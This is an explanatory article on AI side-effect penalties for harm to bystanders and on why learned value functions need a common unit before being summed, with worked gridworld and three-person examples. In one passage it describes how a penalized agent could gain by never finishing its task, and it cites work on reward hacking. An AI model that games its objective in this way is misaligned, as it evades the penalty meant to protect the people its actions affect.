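# Normalizing the learned value functions of different bystanders before adding up side-effect penalties

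## Side-effect penalties for harm to bystanders, and why they need a common unit

An AI system that pursues one goal usually changes other things along the way. For example, a robot that takes the shortest route across a room may break a vase in its path. AI safety researchers call such changes side effects, and one common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the system's score in proportion to the disturbance it causes. A bystander is a person or other agent who is not the system's user or target but whose prospects its actions can affect. When a disturbance harms several bystanders, the penalty has to combine those harms, which requires measuring them in the same unit. However, the estimates the system learns for different bystanders do not share a unit. Normalization attempts to rescale those estimates so that adding or comparing them makes sense.

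Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent (here, the AI system) tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in every state of its surroundings. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it follows a given policy, and a value function, V, assigns a value to every state. Many models also include a discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting (γ = 1), someone who gets −1 for every step and has twelve steps left to the door is in a state with a value of −12. Value functions can describe people as well as machines, and V_i stands for the total future reward that bystander i can expect from a given state, as the AI agent estimates it.

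### The considerate agent

The problem of units shows up clearly in *Be Considerate*, a 2021 preprint by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, Toryn Klassen, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and Sheila McIlraith, who presented a revised version in 2022 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Earlier penalties, such as those of Victoria Krakovna and Alexander Turner with their colleagues, measured how an agent's actions changed what the agent itself could do later. That is a poor measure of harm to people whose abilities and wishes differ from the agent's. In one kitchen test, the next cook had allergies, and only the agent that used that cook's own value function disinfected the room. A change may also harm nobody, and *Be Considerate* quotes an earlier paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on this point: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

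In the basic set-up the AI agent acts first and alone. When it reaches a terminal state, meaning one where its own task is over, the others take their turn, and they follow fixed policies that the agent can neither change nor bargain over. At every ordinary step the agent receives its own reward r₁ times a coefficient α₁. At the last step it receives something extra:

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world, and F(s′) is some aggregate of how good that state is for everyone else. The multipliers α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients. The agent considers only its original reward when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and ignores that reward when α₁ = 0.

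The agent computes F from a set of possible value functions, each with a probability P(V). The set may contain one function per person, several guesses about a single person, or a mixture. Alamdari and colleagues consider three ways of turning the set into one number. The expected-value form averages V(s′) over the set, weighted by probability. The worst-case form takes the lowest V(s′) among the functions with positive probability. The negative-change form also averages, but it replaces each V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. Under this last form, the agent loses reward when it leaves someone worse off than at the start and gains nothing for leaving them better off.

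A small experiment shows that the three forms can lead to different behavior. Six agents enter a grid one at a time from different points, and each wants to play with a doll and then leave by its own entrance. The first agent is the learner, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10. With the expected-value form, its best policy is to leave the doll near the majority of the agents. With the worst-case form, it places the doll to minimize the longest walk any agent must take. With the negative-change form, it returns the doll to where it found it, because moving it anywhere else would lengthen agent 6's walk.

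The agent receives the extra term only at the end, so it might do better by never finishing if it expects the term to be large and negative. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the expected-value form if every step gives the agent a negative reward, later rewards are not discounted, and at least one policy is certain to finish. If any of these conditions is not met, the agent can still have an incentive to never finish.

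None of the three forms has to distinguish one person from another, but a further version gives each agent i its own coefficient α_i and adds up α_i times the expected value of s′ for that agent. The preprint also gives a worst-off form, in which the acting agent receives only the smallest of these weighted values. This form is inspired by the maximin (or "Rawlsian") welfare function, which judges a society by the position of its worst-off member.

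### From values to losses

A penalty for harm needs falls in value more than it needs values, and a fall needs a starting point. The baseline is the state against which the agent measures harm. It may be the initial state, as in the negative-change form, or the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. The choice has consequences. Measured from the initial state, the agent answers for every decline since it began, including those it had no hand in; measured from inaction, it answers only for the difference it made. Bystander i's loss is then

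L_i = max(0, V_i(baseline) − V_i(s′))

so that L_i is zero whenever V_i does not fall. The negative-change form contains the same quantity in other clothes. The smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀) equals V(s₀) minus the loss, and V(s₀) is a fixed number that no action can alter. With no discounting and an agent that is sure to finish, maximizing that form therefore amounts to minimizing a weighted sum of losses. One bystander's gain cannot cancel another's loss in it, although the agent may still harm a person and then do that same person enough good to make up for it.

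Two rules for combining losses will matter. Under the sum rule the penalty is the total of the bystanders' losses, each multiplied by its coefficient if the coefficients differ. Under the maximin rule the penalty depends only on the worst-affected bystander, so the agent tries to make the largest loss as small as it can. This departs a little from the preprint's worst-off form, which looks at how well off people end up and not at how much they have lost. Someone who was badly off from the start and loses nothing can fix the penalty under the preprint's form and cannot under a rule about losses. (With levels, the effect of a coefficient even depends on whether the values are positive or negative.)

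When outcomes are uncertain, L_i becomes an expected loss. The sum rule gives the same answer whether we take the expectation before or after adding. For maximin the order matters, and the simpler convention is to compute each person's expected loss first and then take the largest.

### A caring coefficient is also a choice of unit

Multiplying all of a bystander's rewards by a positive number k multiplies every value of V_i, and therefore every loss L_i, by k. The term α_i · L_i becomes α_i · k · L_i, so the agent behaves as if the rewards had stayed the same and the coefficient had changed from α_i to k · α_i. The same holds under the maximin rule, where the agent compares the products α_i · L_i. In the expected-value form, which has one α₂ for everybody, doubling one person's value function has the same effect on the weighted sum as doubling its probability weight P(V). Adding a constant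 to V_i doesn't change the loss, because the loss is a difference between values and the constant cancels.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates separate coefficients with a garden example. An AI agent, Alice and Bob each want to walk from the same corner to an exit, at −1 per step. Alice has a garden on the shortest path, and she gets −20 if someone walks on her flowers. The agent's coefficients for itself and for Bob are both 1. With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the agent walks through the flowers. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around them. With a coefficient of 10, it builds a fence, which reduces its own reward by 50. The fence also keeps Bob out, so he has to take a longer route.

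If Bob would otherwise trample the garden once, the fence saves Alice a loss of 20. At a coefficient of 1, that is far less than the loss of 50 from building the fence. At a coefficient of 10, it counts as 200, which easily outweighs the fence and Bob's extra steps. The break-even coefficient is 2.5, or slightly higher once Bob's detour is included. If the coefficient stays at 1 but Alice's rewards are written in a unit a tenth the size, she loses 200 when her flowers are trampled and 10 with each step. The agent then builds the fence, even though Alice is no more upset than before and nobody has decided to care about her more.

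The preprint also gives enough numbers to work through a second example, Craft World. This is a grid, loosely modelled on Minecraft, in which agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. In this version both agents act at the same time, so the learner receives α₂ times the other agent's reward at each step instead of a value at the end. The other agent follows a fixed policy, and if the key is never returned, it cannot make its box, which lowers its reward by 100. Alamdari and colleagues trained the learner with α₁ = 1 and different values of α₂, and it settled on one of three policies. The last two columns below show the sum of the two agents' rewards with α₂ = 1, first as the preprint reports them and then with the other agent's rewards 100 times smaller.

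| Learner's policy | Range of α₂ | Learner's reward | Other agent's reward | Weighted total at α₂ = 1 | Same, other's rewards 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | 0 to 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 | −25.23 |
| Returns the key on its way out | 1/90 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | −25.33 |
| Lets the other agent use the key first | above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | −33.25 |

Returning the key lowers the learner's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so the learner returns it once the coefficient α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting for the other agent lowers the learner's reward by a further 8 and raises the other agent's by 8, so the learner starts to wait only when α₂ passes 1. A coefficient of 1 seems sensible because it gives the other agent's reward the same weight as the learner's own and is far above the threshold for returning the key.

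The margin depends entirely on the scale chosen for the rewards. If the other agent's rewards are 100 times smaller, returning the key spares it a loss of only 0.9, while the learner loses 1 by returning it. At a coefficient of 1, the learner now leaves with the key. The coefficient at which the learner's behavior first switches rises from 1/90 to 100/90, and the second switch moves from 1 to 100. The other agent's policy hasn't changed, and it is just as stuck outside the factory.

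These experiments run smoothly because their designers measured every agent's reward in the same unit. Each step carries a penalty of 1 for whichever agent takes it, so one can reasonably add up the steps and fixed penalties that make up the table's total of 58. A finding from the turn-taking version of Craft World also relies on this shared unit. When α₂ rises above zero, the first agent returns the key, which helps the second a lot at little or no loss to itself. When α₂ rises further, the first agent hauls extra materials to the factory, which greatly reduces its own reward and helps the second only slightly, so the average of their rewards falls. The group can call this "too much caring" only because both agents' rewards are already on one scale.

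Outside a gridworld, the agent isn't given that scale. A value function learned from a person's behaviour has an arbitrary unit, since the same behaviour fits any positive multiple of the function equally well. Alamdari and colleagues list as a limitation of their approach that "different agents may gain rewards at very different scales". They describe this as a classic philosophical problem and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) as a place where it has come up in AI safety. They add that one might try to normalize through the caring coefficients, but that suitable coefficients may be hard to find. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* includes among the open research problems how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person, and lists comparing preferences between people as one of the difficulties.

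If the coefficients also have to correct for differences in units, their meaning becomes ambiguous. A coefficient of 10 for Alice may express a decision to give her interests extra weight, or it may correct for her rewards being measured in a large unit, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Welfare economics has long faced the same problem. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem does not determine the weights. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes in its survey of such results that comparisons between people enter the sum through these weights.

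One way to separate unit conversion from weighting is to divide each loss L_i by a normalizer c_i before multiplying by the coefficient α_i. The penalty is then the sum of the terms α_i · L_i / c_i. If c_i has the same unit as L_i, the units cancel, and α_i represents only how much weight the person should get. The comparison between people's losses then depends on how c_i is chosen.

### Ana, Ben and Carla

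A maintenance robot working overnight in a shared building is considering a job that may leave things worse for three people who use the building the next day: Ana, Ben and Carla. The robot has learned a value function for each of them. It also has a list of 20 equally weighted possible states of the building, which show how each person's value varies. Each person's baseline is their value if the robot doesn't do the job. If it does the job, each person's value either stays at the baseline or, with some probability, drops to 0.

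| | Values across the 20 states | Baseline | Risk of dropping to 0 | Expected loss | Share of the summed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 in ten states, 0 in ten | 10 | 60% | 6 | 18% |
| Ben | 50 in eighteen states, 0 in one, 100 in one | 50 | 50% | 25 | 77% |
| Carla | 0 to 9, two states each | 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 5% |

With every coefficient at 1, the sum rule gives a penalty of 32.6, and Ben accounts for 25 of it. The maximin rule also picks out Ben, whose loss is more than four times Ana's. If the robot had time to eliminate only one person's risk, both rules would have it protect Ben.

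But the 6, the 25 and the 1.6 are in three different units, so their total and each person's share of it are as meaningless as they would be for 6 euros, 25 yen and 1.6 dinars. Suppose the robot had learned Ben's values as 5, 0 and 10 instead of 50, 0 and 100. Ben would make all the same choices and run all the same risks, so no observation of him could show which version is right. His expected loss would be 2.5 instead of 25, and his share of the penalty would fall from 77% to 25%. Ana's share would rise to 59%, and the precaution would go to her under either rule. Or suppose that Ben's values stay at 50, 0 and 100 and Carla's are all 20 times larger. Her loss is then 32, slightly more than half of the new total, and the robot protects Carla. Changing the units can make any of the three losses the largest, by any margin.

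The 77% therefore describes only the robot's calculation, unless we also assume that one unit on Ben's scale matters as much as one unit on Ana's or Carla's. That assumption is an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's gain or loss is larger than or equal to another's. A designer who sets all three coefficients to 1 makes this comparison, even if unintentionally.

Some features of the table don't depend on the choice of unit. Ana's baseline is her best value, and in half of the states her value is zero. Ben's baseline is his usual value, halfway between his worst and best values, each of which occurs in one state out of twenty. Carla's values are evenly spread and her baseline is near the bottom, so she has little left to lose by her own standards, but she has the highest risk of losing it.

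## Why a learned value function has no fixed scale

An AI agent has to infer how much a person values a working lift from what the person does, or from which of two options they say they prefer. It looks for a reward function that would explain those choices. When the evidence is behavior, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The agent then computes the person's value function from the fitted rewards, so any freedom in choosing the rewards carries over to the losses.

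More data doesn't remove that freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of it remains with unlimited data for each common kind of evidence. They group together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same evidence, since no learner can tell them apart. An agent that acts for one person can usually use any reward function in the group, because they tend to lead to the same policies. But a penalty that adds up harm to several people depends on how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as on which is worse.

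### Scale and offset

Suppose Ben always follows the policy with the highest total reward. Multiplying all his rewards by 10 multiplies every policy's total by 10. Adding 3 to his reward at every step adds the same amount to every total, as long as all policies run for the same number of steps. Neither change affects which policy is best. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation.

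In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that, for an agent that acts indefinitely and discounts later rewards, multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same number to every reward leaves optimal behavior unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore lead to the same optimal behavior as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare the choice between them to counting in dollars or cents, and call the ambiguity "superficial". They settle it by convention, setting each person's lowest reward to 0 and highest to 1.

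Setting the highest reward to 1 is a convention that makes no important difference when only one person is involved. It matters once the agent subtracts Ben's loss and Carla's loss from the same score. Using 1 for both people then assumes that the gap between their best and worst states is the same size, and neither person's behavior supports that assumption.

The offset causes less trouble than the scale, because a constant added at every step cancels out of the loss. In tasks that can end early, the constant does affect behavior, because a bonus at every step rewards prolonging the task, but behavior still doesn't determine the scale. A reward function that is zero everywhere is a harder problem. It makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the person does, in any number of environments. Unless a learner rules it out by assumption, it may infer that nothing can harm anyone.

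Asking Ana about enough gambles fixes the ratios between all the differences in her values. If she is indifferent between a middling day for certain and a coin toss between her best and worst days, the middling day's value lies exactly halfway between the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such choices determine a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, and Skalse and colleagues extend the result to reward functions. We can therefore learn that losing the lift is twice as bad for Ana as losing the printer without learning how either loss compares with anything that happens to Ben.

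Watching someone who always chooses her best option doesn't reveal how much she values the others. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, describe a diner whose true rewards are 1 for a muffin, 0.99 for a cake and −1 for a bad vegetable soup. She eats the muffin every time. Rewards of 1 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 0.99 for the soup would fit that behavior equally well. If a robot's mistake leaves her only the cake, she loses 0.01 according to the true function and 2 according to the other. Both functions run from −1 to 1, so rescaling by the range would not correct the error.

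### Consistency and intensity

People who contradict themselves turn out to be more informative. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, assumes that mistakes are more common when two options are close. It gives the probability that someone picks A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

where β is the person's consistency. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the better option almost every time. The Boltzmann model applies the same idea to choosing among several actions. If p is the share of the time that the person picks A, we can solve for the gap:

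β · (r(A) − r(B)) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of choosing A equal β times the reward gap between A and the alternative. Here β measures how consistently a person chooses the option they value more. Someone who picks A 90% of the time has log-odds of ln 9 = 2.20, and someone who picks it 60% of the time has log-odds of ln 1.5 = 0.41. These choices determine only the product, so any split between β and the reward gap fits equally well. The two people may be equally consistent, with the first having about five times as much at stake, or A may matter equally to both and the second may have been distracted while answering.

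Skalse and colleagues prove that under Boltzmann noise, comparisons between pieces of behavior determine the reward function almost completely, and far better than error-free comparisons would. However, the theorem assumes that β is known and depends on the exact form of the noise. If people gave the wrong answer with a fixed probability, regardless of the gap in reward between the options, one could learn from the frequencies of their answers only which option they preferred.

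*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same equivalence in an experiment to make simulated people noisier. It divides every difference in reward by a temperature, the inverse of β. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference, so a simulated person who labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time now does so 75% of the time. This matches the formula, since half of 2.20 is 1.10, or ln 3, which corresponds to odds of three to one.

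The usual response is to set the temperature to 1. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) do this explicitly in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, because the data cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the reward. This causes no problem with one decision-maker. With several, fitting each person separately at a temperature of 1 measures each person's rewards in units of that person's own inconsistency. If Ben answered a tenth as consistently as he does now, his fitted rewards would be a tenth as large. This is the same change of unit that cut his share of the summed penalty to 25% in the earlier example.

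Recent work on learning from many people interprets this multiplier in both ways. When the people are annotators hired to label data, it usually represents the quality of their work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats it as the annotator's commitment, from 0 for random labels to 1 for full effort. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each annotator a trust parameter, which is negative for someone who systematically reports the opposite of what the scores imply. That method can learn trust and reward together because all its annotators share one set of underlying scores. The gap between two items is therefore the same for everybody, so any difference in how sharply people choose between them must come from the people. Ana, Ben and Carla have no shared scores, so the robot can't use the same reasoning.

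When the people being modeled are users with their own tastes, the multiplier tends to be treated as a measure of how much they care. *LoRe* (2025), a method by Bose and colleagues, learns a small set of basic reward functions shared by all users and combines them using a vector of weights for each user, so a new user needs only new weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe and describes the weights as how much a user cares about each direction of reward. The ratios between one user's weights do have that meaning, but the overall length of the vector does not, because doubling all the weights changes the predicted choices in the same way as doubling the user's consistency. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) includes both a "rationality parameter" β for choices in general and LoRe's weights for each annotator, and the two multiply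 the same reward difference.

The usual test of these models wouldn't detect a mistake in scale. It measures how often the model correctly predicts which of two responses a user prefers, and multiplying all of that user's weights by 50 changes none of those predictions.

A more basic objection is that how often people choose an option doesn't show how much they prefer it. Someone who prefers ten euros to five picks the ten every time, and also picks keeping their job over losing it every time. The frequencies are identical, so the Bradley–Terry model has to treat the two improvements as equally large. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this argument and adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair of responses, so they don't show these frequencies anyway. In its experiments, the Bradley–Terry model also poorly predicted people's direct ratings of how strong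 their preferences were.

### Just-noticeable differences as a unit

An older tradition in economics bases the unit of value on a person's ability to tell differences apart. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth proposed counting every just perceivable increase in pleasure as equal, whoever feels it. Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can reliably detect a just-noticeable difference, and often define it as the difference at which the person picks the greater of two things 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, between the fitted values. A and B are therefore exactly two just-noticeable differences apart for the person who chose A 90% of the time, and a little over a third of one apart for the person who chose it 60% of the time. A designer who fits each bystander's value function at a temperature of 1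 and adds up the losses is using Edgeworth's unit, probably without meaning to.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued formally for the proposal in 1975. He started from a weak form of majority rule, under which society should prefer one option to another if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. If a change gives one of two people a gain just large enough to notice and the other a loss just too small to notice, half of them prefer the change and nobody objects, so society should make it. The same holds if the two people swap places. Both verdicts can hold only if one person's just-noticeable difference counts the same as the other's, and Ng concluded that society should maximize the plain sum of utilities measured in that unit. Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa reached a similar result in 2019 from a different condition, that society should agree with an individual's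 preference whenever a choice affects only that individual. In their version, each person's weight is the inverse of their just-noticeable difference.

The unit is attractive because an outsider can measure it from choices alone, but it gives more weight to bystanders who make finer distinctions. Amartya Sen objected in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that one step of discrimination need not have the same ethical significance for everyone. A person may distinguish only a few levels of comfort and still care intensely about which one they get, while a trained taster gains influence over the dinner menu just by being able to tell forty wines apart. If a bystander is a piece of software that never chooses inconsistently, its weight would have no upper limit. Ng's majority condition is open to the same doubt, since it lets a barely noticeable gain for one person outweigh an unnoticed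 loss for another, regardless of what either is worth.

Learned value functions also face a practical objection. How consistently a person answers varies with sleep, interest and the wording of the question, and a robot that estimates consistency from a few dozen answers will pick up all of these effects. If Ana answers at the end of a long shift, her answers will be less consistent, and the robot will estimate smaller losses for her.

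### Rewards learned for different users

The problem has also turned up in practice. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model to serve many users. Their method, VPL, compresses a few comparisons labeled by one user into a vector that represents the user's tastes. The reward model then uses that vector to score each state. The simulated tasks included steering through a maze to a user's favorite goal and putting a bowl where the user wanted it.

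The learned rewards had "vastly different scales" for different users. This harmed training, because the agent learned one policy from all users' rewards, and it made the states on which users disagreed difficult to find. Poddar and colleagues explain the differing scales by noting that rewards of 100 and 50 for two states predict the same choice as rewards of 50 and 0. The gap is 50 in both cases, so this example shows a free offset rather than a free scale. The free scale may have another source. In the maze task, the simulated users always preferred the state closer to their goal. When a user's choices are always consistent, the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the size of the learned rewards depends on when training stops and on whatever else limits their size.

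To fix this, Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw reward with the probability, according to the fitted model, that this user would prefer the state to another state drawn from the data. Every user's rewards then lie between 0 and 1. They compared this method in the maze with leaving the rewards alone and with two simpler corrections.

| Treatment of the rewards | Result in the maze |
|---|---|
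| None | Decent success rate |
| Divide by the user's mean reward over a sample of states | Failed badly |
| Divide by the maximum reward in the data | Below the probability method |
| Use the probability of being preferred | Highest success rate |

In a second task, in which a robot arm moves a box, dividing by the maximum did about as well as using the probabilities. Dividing by the mean probably failed because of the free offset. Adding a constant to all of a user's rewards leaves the user's preferences unchanged, but it shifts the mean, which can end up close to zero or negative. Dividing by it can then greatly inflate the rewards or reverse their order. The bowl tasks needed no rescaling because the robot only had to pick the highest-scoring of five places for one user, and changing the unit doesn't change which place scores highest.

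VPL serves one user at a time, so its rescaling only had to make training work. One weakness of using it to compare people is that the probabilities still depend on how consistently each person chooses. With two options, a person who picks A 90% of the time gets scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and a person who picks it 60% of the time gets 0.6 and 0.4. The first person's gap is 0.8 and the second's is 0.2, a ratio of four, compared with a little over five before rescaling.

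For people who are almost perfectly consistent, the scores measure something else, namely the share of other states that a state beats. We can try this on the three bystanders, comparing each state with one drawn at random from the robot's list of 20 and counting ties as half. Ana's drop from 10 to 0 takes her from 0.75 to 0.25. Ben's drop from 50 to 0 takes him from 0.5 to 0.025, and Carla's from 2 to 0 takes her from 0.25 to 0.05. After multiplying by their risks, the expected losses are 0.30 for Ana, 0.24 for Ben and 0.16 for Carla. Ana is now the worst affected, and Ben's share of the sum is 34% instead of 77%. The distances between his values have no influence on this result, which depends only on how many states lie above and below. (Ranking can also serve as a deliberate way to combine people's preferences over policies, a matter for later.)

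### Shaping, which no rescaling can undo

So far the freedom has affected all of a person's values alike. There is another kind that changes them state by state. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this in 1999 as potential shaping, a way to give a learning agent hints without changing what it ought to do. It works like a deposit. The agent pays Φ(s) when it leaves a state and receives Φ(s′), discounted, for the state it enters. Over several steps the payments cancel in pairs, since what comes in on arrival goes out again at the next departure. Only the first payment, −Φ(s₀), is left. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the best one is still the best. Meanwhile the value function has gone from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s).

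Noisy choices don't uniquely determine the reward function either. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that shaping shifts the scores of all the actions available in a state by the same amount, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Kang also states the converse, that two reward functions that produce the same noisy behavior in the same environment with the same discount factor differ only by shaping of this kind. This result goes back to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar.

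This is a serious problem for a side-effect penalty because the loss compares two states, and Φ can differ between them. In the running example, Ana's value is 10 at the baseline and 0 if the job goes wrong. The robot could have learned the values in any of the other rows below instead, and Ana would behave the same way in all of them.

| Φ at the baseline | Φ after the damage | Learned value at the baseline | Learned value after the damage | Ana's apparent change |
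|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Loses 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loses nothing |
| 0 | −15 | 10 | 15 | Gains 5 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | −90 | Loses 100 |

If distortion in the learned values makes a bystander's loss look like a gain or disappear, dividing by a positive normalizer can't restore the loss. The normalizer would also be computed from the distorted values.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that behavior identifies which of two policies is better for a person, and by how much (in units of their noise), if both policies start from the same state. The shift −Φ(s₀) then appears in both totals and cancels. A side-effect loss instead compares two starting states under the same policy, so the shifts generally don't cancel. The paper also gives an example, for a different purpose, that is alarming for side-effect penalties. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability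 that the person chooses it, the reward function explains the person's behavior perfectly, but the value of every state is exactly zero. An agent that learned this reward function would calculate zero loss for that person from any damage to the building.

A learned value function has no fixed scale because a choice shows only which action looks better from where the person stands. It doesn't show how much of the attraction comes immediately and how much comes later. For example, if Ana walks out of her way to reach a building with a working lift, her choice could reflect either the value of being there or a one-off reward for arriving.

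### Assumptions that remove the shaping

Lazzati and colleagues describe three approaches to ambiguous rewards: choosing one reward function by a rule of thumb, adding assumptions or evidence until only one is left, and keeping the whole set of functions that fit. The third seems to suit an agent like that of Alamdari and colleagues, which can plan for the worst of a set of possible value functions. With shaping, however, the set has no worst member unless we cap the size of the rewards. Lazzati and colleagues keep rewards between −1 and 1, but if we do this to everyone's rewards, we have already chosen a unit.

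Economists generally pick one action in each state, called the anchor, and assume its reward is zero. In Kang's account of the proof, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions gives the difference in their long-run value. Since the anchor has no immediate reward, its long-run value comes entirely from the states it leads to. This gives one equation for the value of each state, and the equations have a single solution. The standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus depot replaces its engines, where replacement is the anchor and its cost comes from outside the model.

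For Ana, the anchor might be staying at home. The robot would then have to assume that staying at home is equally good for her whether or not it has broken something. That may be plausible if it broke a lift in an office, but it is plainly wrong if it broke the heating in her flat. No observation can reveal the error, because the anchor places no restriction on behavior. Van der Laan and colleagues show this for a more general method, in which the analyst may fix the average reward under any reference policy, or even the value of every state under that policy, instead of one action's reward. For any bounded set of values the analyst chooses, some reward function matches it and still explains the behavior.

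Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state and not on the action. A shaped reward usually does depend on the action, because different actions lead to different next states, so the assumption rules out most shaping. How much it rules out depends on the environment. If Ana's actions had no effect on her next state, it would rule out no Φ. Kang examines the best-known method based on this assumption, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and finds that it recovers the reward only if three further conditions hold. The environment must be deterministic, its states must be sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training must reach its exact equilibrium. The assumption is also doubtful for people, because they care about actions as well as states. For example, they can dislike climbing the stairs as well as being on the fourth floor.

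Observing a person in several environments can also help. A fitted reward that hides some Φ depends on where each action leads in the original environment, so it may predict the wrong behavior where the same action leads somewhere else. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can redesign the environment can recover the reward, except for its scale and offset, from a small number of well-chosen environments. They also assume that the reward depends only on the state. If it may depend on the next state as well, as in the formula above, the shaped reward predicts the same behavior in every environment with the same discount factor, so observing more environments doesn't help.

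The evidence must also cover the states that the damage would lead to. Skalse and colleagues show that a person's behavior doesn't constrain the rewards for transitions they can't reach from their starting state. If the robot has never seen Ana in a building without a lift, its estimate of her value function there comes from its assumptions.

A more direct method is to ask Ana. The robot can describe two whole days, one that starts in the building as it is and one that starts after the job has gone wrong, and ask which she would prefer and at what odds. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that, given her preferences over gambles on such days, Φ must be the same in all the possible starting states. If these include both versions of the building, Φ cancels out of the loss. Ana's loss then has a definite sign and a definite size relative to her other losses, but its unit is still arbitrary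 because she has only compared her own days with one another.

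## Normalizing by range and by variance

Suppose the robot has asked its questions and only the unit of each bystander's value function is still undetermined. Statistical normalization sets this unit by using the spread of the bystander's values as the normalizer c_i. Any measure of spread works if it grows in proportion to the values and doesn't change when a constant is added to them. Many measures meet these conditions, and the choice among them can change which bystander counts as having lost the most.

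### Formulas and results for the three bystanders

The calculation needs a reference set, meaning the outcomes, with their weights, over which the robot measures the spread. For Ana, Ben and Carla this is the list of n = 20 equally weighted states. Range normalization divides by the gap between the best and the worst value:

c_i = max V_i(s) − min V_i(s)

Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation, where m_i is the mean of the person's values:

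c_i = √( (1/n) · Σ (V_i(s) − m_i)² )

Informal accounts sometimes divide by the variance itself. This is a mistake because variance is in squared units, so the result still depends on the arbitrary unit, but inversely. Ben's variance is 250, so his loss of 25 would become 0.1. If the robot had learned his values as 5, 0 and 10, his loss would be 2.5, his variance 2.5 and the result 1.

Two less common measures avoid squaring. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance from the person's median value M_i:

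c_i = (1/n) · Σ |V_i(s) − M_i|

The mean absolute difference is the average gap between two states drawn at random from the list:

c_i = (1/n²) · Σ Σ |V_i(s) − V_i(t)|

The expected losses before normalization were 6 for Ana, 25 for Ben and 1.6 for Carla.

| Measure of spread | c for Ana | c for Ben | c for Carla | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Carla's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 100 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
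| Standard deviation | 5 | 15.81 | 2.87 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 0.56 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.20 | 5.00 | 0.64 |
| Mean absolute difference | 5 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 2.63 | 0.48 |

The losses can be compared only within a row. Normalizing by range makes Ana the worst affected, with more than twice Ben's loss. Normalizing by standard deviation makes Ben's loss larger than hers, and normalizing by mean absolute deviation makes it more than four times hers.

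The reason is how their values are distributed. A standard deviation can't be more than half the range, and it reaches half only when the values are split evenly between two levels, as Ana's are. With 20 equally weighted states, the standard deviation is smallest relative to the range when one state sits at each end and the other 18 lie exactly halfway between, as Ben's do. Switching from range to standard deviation therefore doubles Ana's normalized loss and multiplies Ben's by 6.3. This is the largest relative shift possible between two people with 20 states, and the maximum grows without limit as the number of states increases.

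The drops also differ in how unusual they would be. Ben's fall from 50 to 0 covers only half his range, but it puts him 3.2 standard deviations below his usual day. Ana's fall from 10 to 0 covers her entire range, but it is a drop of two standard deviations, and she spends half her days at 0 anyway.

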